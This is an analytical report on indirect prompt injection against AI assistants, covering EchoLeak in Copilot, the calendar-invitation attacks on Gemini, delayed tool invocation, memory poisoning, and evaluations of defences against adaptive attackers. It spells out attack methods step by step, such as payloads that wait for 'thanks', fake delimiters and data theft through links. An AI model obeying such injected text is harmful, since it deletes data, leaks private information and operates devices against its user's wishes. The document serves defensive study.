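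Willison is right that the pattern was not new. The Slack AI attack fits Ravia's definition well, because a message in a public channel caused the assistant to disclose a key from a private one. But the term does describe a problem that a classifier can miss when it examines an email by itself. Aim's email looked like ordinary office correspondence, and the danger came from letting an outsider's text control what happened to internal data. Aim had a commercial interest in the term, because it was selling a product to detect scope violations.

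### Five months to a fix

Microsoft first tried to fix the flaw in April 2025 but found further security problems around it in May, according to Goldman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the company finished the patch that month. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing its findings on 11 June, the day Microsoft released its advisory.

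Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He thought the delay was partly due to the attack's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Nobody has reported an attacker using EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that no customers were affected, and Aim did not know of any victims. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the flaw as "Exploitation: none" three days after publication, according to the official record reproduced by GCVE (2025). In the same record, the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 7.5, lower than Microsoft did, partly because it judged that the damage stayed within the affected system.

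Microsoft runs Copilot and was best placed to look for signs of an attack, but outsiders cannot check its conclusion. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak to illustrate this problem. The public advisories leave out the information needed to show exactly why Copilot complied. To judge whether the patch was adequate, investigators would need logs of what Copilot read and wrote, any record of the model's reasoning, and a history of changes to its defences.

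### Which repairs would have worked

Aim's demonstration had to get past every defence in turn, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it, though some fixes would have been much easier to get around than others.

| Repair | Effect on EchoLeak | What an attacker could still try |
|---|---|---|
| Train the classifier to recognise this email | Blocks this wording | Rewording the email |
| Redact reference-style links and images | Blocks the links and images that Aim used | Finding another notation that the filter misses |
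| Stop the Teams service from fetching arbitrary addresses | Blocks this route for images | Using another permitted service, or a link for the victim to click |
| Load no images from addresses that the model writes | Blocks all theft through automatic images | Using a link or a tool that can send data |
| Keep outside email out of answers based on internal files | Keeps the instructions away from those files | Sending the payload from a colleague's account |

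The first three repairs would have stopped only this version of the attack or close variants. Checkmarx's *EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) Show us That AI Security is Challenging* uses link redaction to show how hard it is to build a defence from a list of forbidden patterns. Microsoft could make the filter harder to evade by checking addresses after the app has converted the Markdown, when the model's choice of notation no longer matters. Even then, a filter that trusted every Microsoft address might have let the Teams address through.

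In a July article on its defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic measures, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier was probabilistic. Link redaction and the content security policy were deterministic, but such rules guarantee protection only in the cases they cover. EchoLeak got past both because link redaction missed one notation and the policy allowed a server that would contact any address. Microsoft also says that it looks for variants of each reported flaw. Its example is its response to an image attack that Rehberger had reported, and EchoLeak used a variant of that attack.

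Refusing to load images from addresses written by the model would have been a stronger fix with little loss of usefulness, since Copilot can answer most office questions without showing images from other websites. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar view in a table of possible defences, where they expect a strict content security policy to stop the automatic theft but not the injection itself. Copilot already had a policy, so a strict one would have to exclude services like the Teams proxy. The table's entries are predictions. Reddy and Gujral refer to "our tests" in one sentence, but they state in their discussion of the paper's limitations that they ran no experiments.

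Blocking images would not stop an assistant from leaking data if it can visit websites itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025. An email contained hidden instructions for the assistant to find private information in the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing that information. The request came from the service's servers, so a rule in the user's browser could not have stopped it.

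Keeping outside email separate from internal files would have stopped the attack at the earliest stage. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, but their table marks the same measure as failing against zero-click theft. The text is more convincing than the table if the software strictly enforces the separation, because instructions that never enter the context cannot affect the answer. However, employees often need outside email and internal files together, for instance to compare a client's email with the contract.

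Companies could have made this choice before the patch. Aim's question-and-answer page says that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore outside email. Ravia's report says instead that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but the question-and-answer page is more specific. That page also says that Copilot's default configuration probably left most organisations exposed.

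Microsoft appears to have made both narrow and broad fixes. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now strips reference-style links and embedded images from outside content, and that the patches reportedly added options to restrict its use of outside communications. Stripping links from an incoming email does not stop the model from writing a new link in its reply, so Copilot still has to check what it sends to the browser.

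## February–August 2025: calendar invitations that took over Gemini

In February 2025, a month after Microsoft learned of EchoLeak, Google received a report about its own assistant, with videos attached. In the videos, Gemini deleted a meeting, turned on a boiler and put its user on camera in a Zoom call. The instructions had arrived in the titles of calendar invitations and, in some tests, in the subject lines of emails. The report came from Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University and the Technion, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, whose paper on the work is *Invitation Is All You Need!*

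Nassi and Cohen had helped build Morris II, but tested that worm only on their own email program. This time Nassi and colleagues attacked three assistants already in public use: Gemini on the web, the Gemini mobile app, and a Gemini-based version of Google's voice assistant, Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts so that nobody else would be affected. The paper assesses the danger to private individuals with Gmail accounts, so it doesn't establish what an employer's administrator could have blocked, although employees use the same mail and calendar services.

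The attacker in the study knows the victim's email address, can send an email or invitation, and has no special training in attacking AI models. Nassi and colleagues suggest several possible attackers, including a burglar, a boss who wants to know where an employee is, and a colleague who wants to read someone's mail.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair say on the study's website that the attack also worked through the titles of shared Google Docs. In the calendar tests, the victim triggered the attack by asking Gemini an ordinary question, such as what their next events were.

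### Getting the event onto the calendar

A Google Calendar setting determines whether a stranger's event appears before the user has responded to the invitation. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people keep the default and that many attackers are acquaintances. They also cite a warning on Google's help page that the known-senders option can reveal who is missing from the user's contacts, which they think could put people off this safer setting. It might, for example if the sender is a client, but the researchers have no data on how people choose.

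A stranger can also become a known sender. According to Google, once a user has interacted with someone, that person's later invitations go onto the calendar automatically. An attacker could therefore send a harmless email, wait for a reply and then send the malicious invitation.

Sources disagree about whose invitations Google Calendar adds automatically by default, so it is unclear how many accounts are open to strangers. In an August 2026 notice to administrators, Google gives the default as "From everyone". Calendly, in its help page *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, says that by default Calendar automatically adds only events from people the user has dealt with before.

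If an employer tightens the setting, the new default does not affect events already on a calendar (Google, *Automatically add events to calendars*), so someone still has to find and delete any malicious ones. Users can also override the new default unless an administrator has limited their choices. Zorz (2026) reports in *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* that email security companies have warned of a sharp rise in attacks that use malicious invitations.

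### Five classes of attack

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios and divide them into five classes, according to what the injected text manages to reach.

Short-term context poisoning affects the current conversation. In one test, the victim asked Google Assistant about their meetings, and it read out a false medical diagnosis followed by abuse and a wish that the victim would die. This required only the tool that lists calendar events. Every other class of attack also starts with hostile text entering the context.

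Long-term memory poisoning puts the attacker's text into Gemini's "Saved Info", where it can affect later conversations. The paper's example is a stored instruction to keep recommending a particular investment. The researchers did not test this type of attack themselves but relied on an earlier demonstration by Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind the 2024 attacks on Copilot and ChatGPT.

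In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the malicious text also does the damage. One event title contained instructions for Gemini to delete a random upcoming meeting but leave the malicious event alone. After the victim asked for the week's events and then thanked Gemini, it deleted a meeting. The researchers also got Gemini to add events.

In automatic agent invocation, the calendar agent fetches the text and a second agent carries out the instruction. For example, Gemini used its Google Home agent to open the windows of an apartment.

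Automatic app invocation extends the attack from Gemini to other apps on the victim's phone. The researchers used Gemini's "Utilities" agent, which can open apps, to start Zoom and the web browser. These apps have their own permissions, such as camera access, that Gemini's other agents may lack. The researchers call this "on-device lateral movement", after the term for an intruder moving from one part of a network to another.

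The classes overlap; according to the paper, automatic agent invocation is a form of tool misuse. The classes are still useful for judging defences. For example, a rule that blocks unwanted calendar deletions does not stop an instruction to open Zoom.

### Instructions that wait for "thanks"

Many of the payloads contained instructions for Gemini to act only after the user typed a particular word. Rehberger had named this technique delayed tool invocation and reported it to Google in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard.

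He had noticed that Google already had a defence against injected instructions. If Gemini read untrusted content, such as an email from outside, it would not use its more sensitive tools in the same turn of the conversation. In his tests, an injected instruction could make Gemini search for flights, hotels or YouTube videos, but not open the user's mail or documents.

The restriction lasted only until the end of the turn. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes an email in which Rehberger told Gemini to find a document about cats in the user's Drive and print its text when the user made their next request. Gemini showed the email's contents when the user asked about it, but did not open the document. When the user then asked something else, Gemini searched Drive and copied the document into the conversation.

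Google's rule failed because it applied only to the turn in which outside text arrived, but that text stayed in the context for the rest of the session. By the second turn, the newest input was the user's own message, and Gemini treated the tool call as something the user wanted.

Rehberger considered the impact limited at the time because Google had closed the image route he could otherwise have used to send himself the document. But he warned that the technique would become much more serious if attackers found another way to get data out, or if Google gave Gemini tools that could change things. Techzine reports that Google took no further steps against delayed tool invocation once there was no known way to steal the data.

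Rehberger used the technique again to attack Gemini's long-term memory, a feature then available only to paying Gemini Advanced subscribers. He reported the attack in December 2024 and published it in early 2025. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions. When a user asked Gemini to summarise it, the summary looked normal until the end, where it included a conditional instruction to save false facts about the user. It then asked whether the user would like to know more about Einstein. When the user answered "yes", Gemini stored the claims that the user was 102 years old and believed the Earth was flat.

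The closing question made the attack more reliable because it prompted the user to reply with the trigger word. An attentive user could still have noticed the attack, since the instruction was visible in the summary and Gemini showed a notice when it saved a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the problem as low. Rehberger recommended that once a conversation contained untrusted data, Gemini ask for confirmation before any sensitive tool call, no matter how many turns had passed.

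The calendar study used triggers that people type without thinking. The payloads for home devices accepted "thanks", "thank you", "sure" or "great", and others accepted almost any English word. Few users would avoid all of these words for a whole conversation. By 2025 Gemini also had the kind of tools Rehberger had warned about, which could delete events, operate household devices and open web addresses.

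The titles also helped the attacks by imitating the markers that separate calendar data from the rest of the context, so that the text after them would look like instructions rather than part of an event's name. They included false statements that the user had asked Gemini to take on a new role, such as controlling the home. Gemini could judge whether the markers and statements were real only from the text itself.

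### Why separating the agents did not stop the attack

The attack on the boiler broke neither of Google's rules for keeping its agents apart, which let only the orchestrator start an agent and showed it only the agent's output:

1. The victim asks Gemini about their meetings, and the orchestrator starts the calendar agent.
2. The calendar agent fetches the event titles, including the malicious one, and returns them as its output.
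3. The orchestrator lists the meetings for the victim. The malicious title is now in its context, along with an instruction to turn on the boiler when the victim says thanks.
4. The victim types "thanks".
5. The orchestrator treats the condition as met, starts the Google Home agent and gives it the command.
6. The Google Home agent turns on the boiler, as it would for any request from the orchestrator.

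The calendar agent never contacted the Google Home agent, and neither could see the other's context. This isolation protects the system if one agent goes wrong and tries to use another. In this attack, hostile text in the event titles reached the orchestrator through the calendar agent's output, which had to include those titles. The text then took control of the orchestrator, which is allowed to start every agent.

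The paper is less clear about this in its remedies. It recommends isolating the agents' contexts and letting them share only their output with the orchestrator, but it says Gemini already worked this way. It also suggests asking the user to confirm when one agent uses several tools in a single run of the model. That check alone would not catch a delayed instruction, because the victim's first message triggers the calendar lookup and the second triggers the boiler.

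Another of the paper's proposals fits the attack better. The assistant would need the user's confirmation to start other agents after a tool had brought in outside data. This is close to what Rehberger had recommended. The drawback is that many legitimate requests would also need confirmation, because they too require the assistant to act on outside text. An employee might, for example, ask Gemini to read a client's email and book the meeting it proposes.

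### Stealing six meeting titles with two invitations

To steal data from the calendar, an attacker had to make Gemini write a web address containing the private information and then open it. Nassi and colleagues used a separate invitation for each step.

The first invitation contained instructions for Gemini to begin any answer about the calendar with a "source" link, then list the day's events as usual. The link led to a server that records incoming requests, and Gemini was to add the names of the events to the end of the link's address. The second invitation contained instructions to open that link when the user typed "thanks". It also included a false claim that Gemini had opened a link for this user before, presumably to make Gemini less likely to reply that it could not.

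When the victim asked about their meetings, the calendar agent returned both malicious titles along with the real ones. Gemini put the link at the top of its answer. When the victim thanked Gemini, the Utilities agent opened the link in the phone's browser, which sent the titles of six meetings to the server. The researchers had filled the calendar with test entries, including a "classified meeting" and a "secret meeting".

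Gemini used a tool to open an ordinary web page, so the victim never had to click the link, unlike in the 2024 attacks on Slack AI and Copilot. For the same reason, a strict rule about images, which could have stopped EchoLeak, would not have stopped this attack.

The theft was easier to notice than EchoLeak. The answer displayed an unfamiliar link containing the names of the victim's own meetings, and the browser opened after the user said "thanks". The data had gone by then, but a suspicious user would have had something to report.

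The malicious titles were also visible to anyone who looked at the calendar itself. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* describes a way to make them less conspicuous. The list of calendar events showed only five and put the rest behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini read them all. An attacker could send six invitations and put the payload in the last one. The extra invitations only help to hide the payload, although Tom's Guide presents them as possibly necessary for the attack to work.

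### Email subjects, location, video and home devices

The email version of the theft needed only one message, so the two separate carriers in the calendar attack were convenient but not necessary. The email's subject line contained instructions for Gemini to list some recent emails whenever the user asked about their inbox, and to add a link containing the subject of an email from a particular sender. It also contained instructions to write the delayed instruction into Gemini's own answer, so that the user's next "thanks" would make Gemini open the link.

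The request that reached Nassi and colleagues' server contained the subject of one email, although they describe the attack as stealing a user's emails. A subject line can be sensitive, and the same method might be able to carry more text, but the demonstration did not show that an attacker could copy whole messages or an entire mailbox. The payload also named the sender of the targeted email, so the attacker had to know or guess at least one of the victim's correspondents.

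To find the victim's location, the researchers used an invitation title that made Gemini open their website in the phone's browser. Any website receives the internet address of a device that visits it, which gives a rough location. On the paper's scale, this identifies a neighbourhood or town, so an employer could perhaps tell that someone was in another city, but not which building they were in. The same page started downloading a file to the phone. The paper does not report that the file was opened or that it installed anything.

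The Zoom attack was more intrusive. A malicious title contained instructions for Gemini to open a link to the attacker's Zoom meeting, and after the victim said thanks, the phone joined the meeting and began to transmit video. The researchers also achieved this with an email subject line. The attack required Zoom on the victim's phone, and the victim would probably have noticed the app opening, but even a few seconds of video could be a serious invasion of privacy.

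The thefts, the download, the location test and the Zoom call worked only on Android because they depended on its permissions for opening other apps. They affected the Gemini app for Android and Google Assistant, but not Gemini on the web or on an iPhone. The paper does not apply this restriction to the attacks on home devices, which Gemini's mobile app controlled through the Google Home agent.

Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the home demonstration in a new apartment in Tel Aviv, where the lights went out and the shutters on four windows rolled up. The paper says that Gemini opened the windows and warns that a burglar could climb in. If Gemini opened the shutters instead, as Wired reports, the attack would have exposed the rooms to view but not necessarily let anyone inside. The demonstration still shows that text in an invitation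 can have physical effects.

These attacks also required the victim to have connected devices that Gemini could control, and the command had to match how the household had set them up. The paper lists the victim's email address as the only thing an attacker must know. That seems insufficient for a burglar who has never seen the apartment, although a former partner might already know how the devices are set up.

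### What the researchers demonstrated and what they inferred

According to the paper, the researchers recorded demonstrations of all 14 threats and shared the videos with Google. The paper's detailed descriptions support 11 of the threats. For the other three, it relies on Rehberger's work or on arguments based on what the researchers had already done.

| Scenario | Where the payload was | Android only? | Evidence |
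|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive reply | Event title | No | Demonstrated |
| Promotion of an investment | Event title | No | Demonstrated |
| Phishing link | None tested | No | Inferred from the investment promotion |
| False information in memory | Uploaded document | No | Rehberger's earlier demonstration |
| Deleting or adding meetings | Event title | No | Demonstrated |
| Windows, boiler and lights (three scenarios) | Event title | No | Demonstrated |
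| File download and location (two scenarios) | Event title | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Zoom video | Event title or email subject | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Theft of meeting titles | Two event titles | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Theft of an email subject | Email subject | Yes | Demonstrated |
| Worm | None tested | Yes | Inferred from the email theft |

There is strong evidence that attackers could use Gemini for phishing. Gemini had already recommended a project on the fundraising site Kickstarter and shown a link to it, and an attacker could replace that link with one to a fake login page. Nassi and colleagues expect users to trust a link from Google's assistant more than one in an ordinary email. That is reasonable, but they did not test it on anyone, or measure how many people would enter a password on the fake page.

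The worm is more speculative. It would have to collect the addresses of the victim's contacts from stolen emails, pass them to the attacker's server and send those people new malicious emails. The experiment leaked only one subject line. Nobody showed Gemini extracting a list of contacts, or a second victim's assistant spreading the attack further.

The paper also predicts two other kinds of attack, which are plausible but which the study did not test. One would need no request from the user, because some software, such as Apple Intelligence, summarises messages automatically when they arrive. The other would leave instructions in public places for anyone's assistant to find, such as in the name of a fake restaurant on Google Maps.

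The researchers' accounts disagree on some smaller points. The paper's summary table lists Google Docs as the carrier for the first four scenarios, but the text says that calendar titles delivered the abuse and the investment promotion. The payload printed for the lights is an instruction to open the window. The abstract of the conference talk by Nassi and colleagues puts the number of attacks at 15 instead of 14. These look like editing mistakes, and nothing in Google's response suggests it doubted that the attacks worked. Still, the discrepancies make the printed account harder to check without the videos.

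A more important gap is that the paper reports no success rates. It does not include how many titles the researchers tried before they found ones that worked, or how often those worked again. A video proves that an attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. The paper rates 73 percent of the threats as high to critical risk, but this rating does not use measured success rates.

### Disclosure and Google's response

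Nassi and colleagues submitted their report and videos through Google's bug bounty programme on 22 February 2025. They also asked several Google employees to pass the report on to the right people. Google asked for 90 days to develop and release its defences, and the two sides met by video on 6 March.

The 90 days ended in late May. On 26 June, Google asked the researchers to include a statement in their paper. The findings became public in August, five and a half months after the report. The OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, is dated 6 August. The researchers presented the attacks that week at the Black Hat security conference, according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. They had attacked only themselves, although the OECD entry's statement that the flaw had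 allowed access to "users' emails" could suggest real victims.

In its statement, Google thanked the researchers and said their report had led it to speed up work already in progress. The measures it listed were more frequent user confirmation for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said these had reached all users before the researchers published. It also reran the original attacks, along with many variations, and reported that the new defences held.

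Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with recordings of them working on its own products. Its longer statement also said the researchers had helped it stop a "novel" attack. Using calendar titles to control a home was new, but the attack relied on a technique Google had known about for 15 months, in which an instruction waits for the user's next message and then triggers a tool. Google had left that problem open while it blocked the known ways for data to get out.

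Google published no figures from its tests, so outsiders cannot tell from its statement how much protection the changes provided. The paper says that the measures Google described in June were either ineffective or not yet in place during the experiments, but it does not say which was true of each measure. Yair's employer, SafeBreach (2026), later wrote that Google had put "significant effort" into stopping these attacks.

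## 2025: filters, training and confirmation prompts

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described most of the defences that the company later named in its statement to the calendar researchers. It came out on 13 June, two days after Aim published EchoLeak, and credits Nassi, Cohen and Yair among the researchers who helped. Google added these defences to an existing assistant, so they are meant to catch an outsider's text before it reaches the context, weaken its influence there or block the harm afterwards.

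### One invitation and Google's defences

Suppose a stranger sends an employee an invitation whose title contains two instructions for Gemini. One is to put the names of the day's meetings into a web link at the top of its answer. The other is to delete the next meeting when the employee says thanks. The employee then asks Gemini what is on the calendar.

Injection classifiers check the content first. Google trained them on a catalogue of attacks it had compiled with outside researchers, and was still introducing them in June 2025. If everything the user has asked about looks malicious, Gemini gives no answer. If only some of it does, Gemini leaves that part out, so the employee should get a list of meetings without the stranger's event.

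If the classifiers miss the title, it enters the context surrounded by reminders to do what the user asked and to ignore any instructions in the content, a technique Google calls "security thought reinforcement". Google had also trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore injected instructions.

If Gemini follows the instructions in the title anyway, the app still checks the reply. It does not display images from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's method of stealing data would fail. Links are harder to block because users need many of them. Gemini removes links that Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous websites, flags as unsafe. A server that the attacker set up that morning may not be flagged yet, so the link in this example could remain in the reply.

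Gemini shows the employee the event and requires confirmation before deleting it. This can work even when the classifiers and the model both fail to detect the attack, because the employee knows whether they wanted the event deleted.

Google also tells users when it has blocked something. If only part of the material looked suspicious, the notice reads "Some content was excluded for security reasons", according to Google's help page for administrators. The notice may lead the employee to find the malicious event, but it could also help an attacker, who can send invitations to their own account and learn from the notices which wordings the classifiers catch.

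### Microsoft's approach and spotlighting

Microsoft's published defences are similar. Its classifier, Prompt Shields, checks for known injection techniques in several languages, and Microsoft 365 Copilot uses injection classifiers at multiple layers, according to Microsoft's documentation. Some of Copilot's actions require the user's consent. In Outlook, for example, it can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. Administrators can also use sensitivity labels to stop Copilot from accessing particular files, which limits what a successful injection can reach.

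Microsoft says that it designs its systems on the assumption that some injections will succeed. It still tries to make them rarer, and its best-known method for doing so is spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

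- Delimiting puts a special marker before and after the outside text.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so the mark runs through the whole text.
- Encoding converts the text into another notation, such as base64, which capable models can read but which looks nothing like an ordinary instruction.

In each case, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

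The Microsoft researchers tested these methods on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting cut the attacks' success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from around 50 percent to 3.1 percent, and encoding to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 much worse at ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommended it only for the most capable models, such as GPT-4.

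They warned that an attacker could imitate the delimiters, as the titles in the calendar study imitated Google's markers. The other two versions are harder to imitate, but the test attacks were all variations on one simple request, and none was adapted to the defence. Microsoft nonetheless made spotlighting part of Prompt Shields in 2025.

The two companies' measures differ in whether they enforce a rule or only improve the odds:

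| Measure | Google | Microsoft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Checks content before Gemini uses it | Prompt Shields | Lowers the probability of an attack succeeding |
| Reminders or marks around outside text | Security thought reinforcement | System instructions and spotlighting | Lowers the probability |
| Limits on images | Does not display outside images | Blocks a reported image route and its variants | Blocks by rule |
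| Limits on links | Removes links judged unsafe | Blocks certain untrusted links | Blocks by rule, but only the links it covers |
| User approval | Asks before risky actions, such as deleting an event | Leaves the user to send a drafted email | Blocks by rule until the user approves |

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) classes user confirmation as deterministic. The request for approval is deterministic if the software enforces it, but the protection as a whole is not, because a user can approve the deletion of a meeting without reading the request.

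### Training Gemini against automated attackers

Training the model also makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out, but Google published much more evidence about training than about its classifiers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, attacked its own models and then trained Gemini 2.5 on the results.

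In the calendar test, a conversation with Gemini already contains private information, such as the user's passport number. The user then asks Gemini to summarize a meeting invitation shared by the attacker. The invitation contains an instruction to copy the passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the tool for updating events with the correct number. A second test uses email.

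The attacker knows neither the number nor what the user has said before, so the same malicious text has to work in many different conversations. Shi and colleagues developed each text on one set of synthetic conversations and measured its success on others. Writing attacks by hand was too slow for this, a problem that Google DeepMind (2025) says gets worse as models change quickly. The team used three automated methods:

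- In Actor-Critic, one model proposes a text and another suggests improvements, guided by a score for how likely Gemini was to obey.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plainly worded request and keeps those that make success more likely.
- TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, rewrites the request in ordinary language. It sees only Gemini's replies and keeps the versions that bring them closest to the desired tool call.

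When Gemini 2.0 had no added defences, at least one attack method succeeded in more than 70 percent of test conversations in every scenario. Producing a highly successful attack text cost less than $10.

The team then trained Gemini on the attacks, a technique called adversarial training. They generated thousands of variations of the successful attack texts and placed them in a wide range of conversations. They paired each with a response in which Gemini did what the user had asked and ignored the injected instruction. Fine-tuning on these pairs, followed by reinforcement learning, taught Gemini 2.5 to respond the same way. Its score on a public leaderboard still matched those of other top models, so the training did not noticeably reduce its general ability.

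The researchers ran the three methods again, this time developing new texts against Gemini 2.5. These are the success rates for stealing a passport number:

| Test | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
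| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |

The average fell by about 47 percentage points. But an attacker can choose the best method, and in the calendar test that method still worked almost every time. This may be partly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues suggest that it may also be because Gemini 2.5 was more capable than its predecessor. They had found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack.

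Before developing the new attacks, the team tried 1,799 prompts containing texts that had worked on Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92 percent on the old model and 18 percent on the new one. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped there. The 18 percent is an average over several tools and kinds of data, while the 94.6 percent is for the best text in a single scenario, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 94.6 percent figure is more informative about the risk from a determined attacker.

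Spotlighting did badly against the same kind of adaptive attack. Actor-Critic texts developed against undefended Gemini 2.0 worked 18 percent of the time once spotlighting was added, but the success rate rose to 82 percent when the texts were developed against the model with spotlighting in place.

A simple warning after the retrieved content, telling the model not to reveal private information, worked much better. It limited TAP's success rate to 10.8 percent on Gemini 2.0, even when TAP could adapt to the warning, and to 6.2 percent when combined with the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5. This is good evidence for using several defences together, although the warning would hinder a user who wants Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent.

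Shi and colleagues tested only attacks that try to trigger one extra tool call as soon as the content arrives. They did not report tests of instructions that wait for the user to say "thanks", and they suspect that the warning and some of the classifiers would do worse against more complicated attacks. They also tested the model without the other protections in Google's products, so the figures do not show how often an attack on Workspace would succeed.

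### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations applied the same kind of test to twelve defences developed by other people (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Most of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and the rest were meant to stop jailbreaks. In the original evaluations, most had attack success rates near zero. The researchers got past all twelve, with success rates above 90 percent for most.

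The team needed only broadly familiar kinds of attack, and for each defence it chose the method it thought most likely to work. A program wrote an attack text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people tried to write injections.

The successful attack texts exploited the way each defence worked. One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on task. This did little to help when the attack presented the malicious action as a necessary step in carrying out that request. Some texts imitated routine office procedures to get past filters.

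A defence called MELON was harder to bypass. It runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the assistant makes the same tool calls in both runs, MELON treats the outside text as their cause. When the attacking program was given details of how MELON worked, it found texts that told the assistant to do nothing harmful if its task was to summarise, and these succeeded 95 percent of the time.

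Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an assistant handles tasks such as workplace messages and travel. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the choice of attack matters:

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adaptive attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
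| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google's filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and performed best against the adaptive one, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence added, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly on this test. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

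At least one human competitor succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the competitors and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them.

### Why a fixed set of attacks says so little

A test on a fixed set of attack texts estimates the average probability that a text in the set gets past a defence. The set is written in advance, often before the defence existed. An attacker looks for the text most likely to get through, among all possible texts. A developer can bring the average close to zero by training a classifier to recognise the texts in the set, yet leave the highest probability among all possible texts almost unchanged.

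Even an accurate average can be misleading when an attacker can try many times. As a hypothetical calculation, suppose a classifier catches 99 percent of malicious invitations and an attacker sends n of them. Assume also that each invitation's chance of getting through is independent of what happens to the rest. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is 1 percent for one invitation, about 10 percent for ten and 63 percent for a hundred. It is over 99 percent for 500 invitations, which an attacker could spread across a company's staff.

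The independence assumption is unrealistic. A hundred copies of the same title will probably all fail or all get through, so the attacker has to vary the wording. But an attacker can do better than the formula suggests by testing different titles on their own account, as Nassi and colleagues did, and sending victims only one that has already worked.

Even if an instruction gets past the classifier, the model may not follow it. If the model followed only 20 percent of the instructions that reached it, the chance of success per invitation would fall from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and a hundred invitations would have an 18 percent chance of at least one success. This also assumes that the two defences fail independently, but a title that reads like a routine company procedure might get past both for the same reason.

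### False alarms, approvals and the attacker's costs

A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate content. In early tests on Gemini 1.5, Shi and colleagues used a classifier that wrongly flagged 82 percent of harmless emails with the Flash version of the model and 31 percent with Pro. An office would probably see fewer errors, because the test emails were spam and the classifier came from a system for detecting objectionable content. Asking the model to check its own work produced false alarms in at most 2 percent of cases.

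Even a low rate of false positives matters, because nearly all the invitations an assistant reads are genuine. If Gemini wrongly excludes one, the employee may miss a meeting. The notice tells them that something is missing, and Google lets users report mistakes, but they would still have to check the calendar themselves.

Confirmation prompts have a similar problem. If an assistant asks before every action, people may start approving requests automatically, which security specialists call approval fatigue. If it asks before only a few, an attacker can look for a harmful action that doesn't require confirmation. Microsoft acknowledges that asking for consent affects the user's experience, but neither company's account includes data on how often people approve actions they did not want, which would be very important for judging the protection. Researchers later found ways around confirmations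 in real products.

Google argues that layered defences make an attack harder and more expensive, and push attackers towards methods that are easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues' results give this some support. In the scenarios where their search succeeded, it typically needed 13 attempts to find a working text against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence, and 46 with PIGuard. In one of the competition's challenges, 11 percent of people's submissions worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON, compared with 0.4 percent with it.

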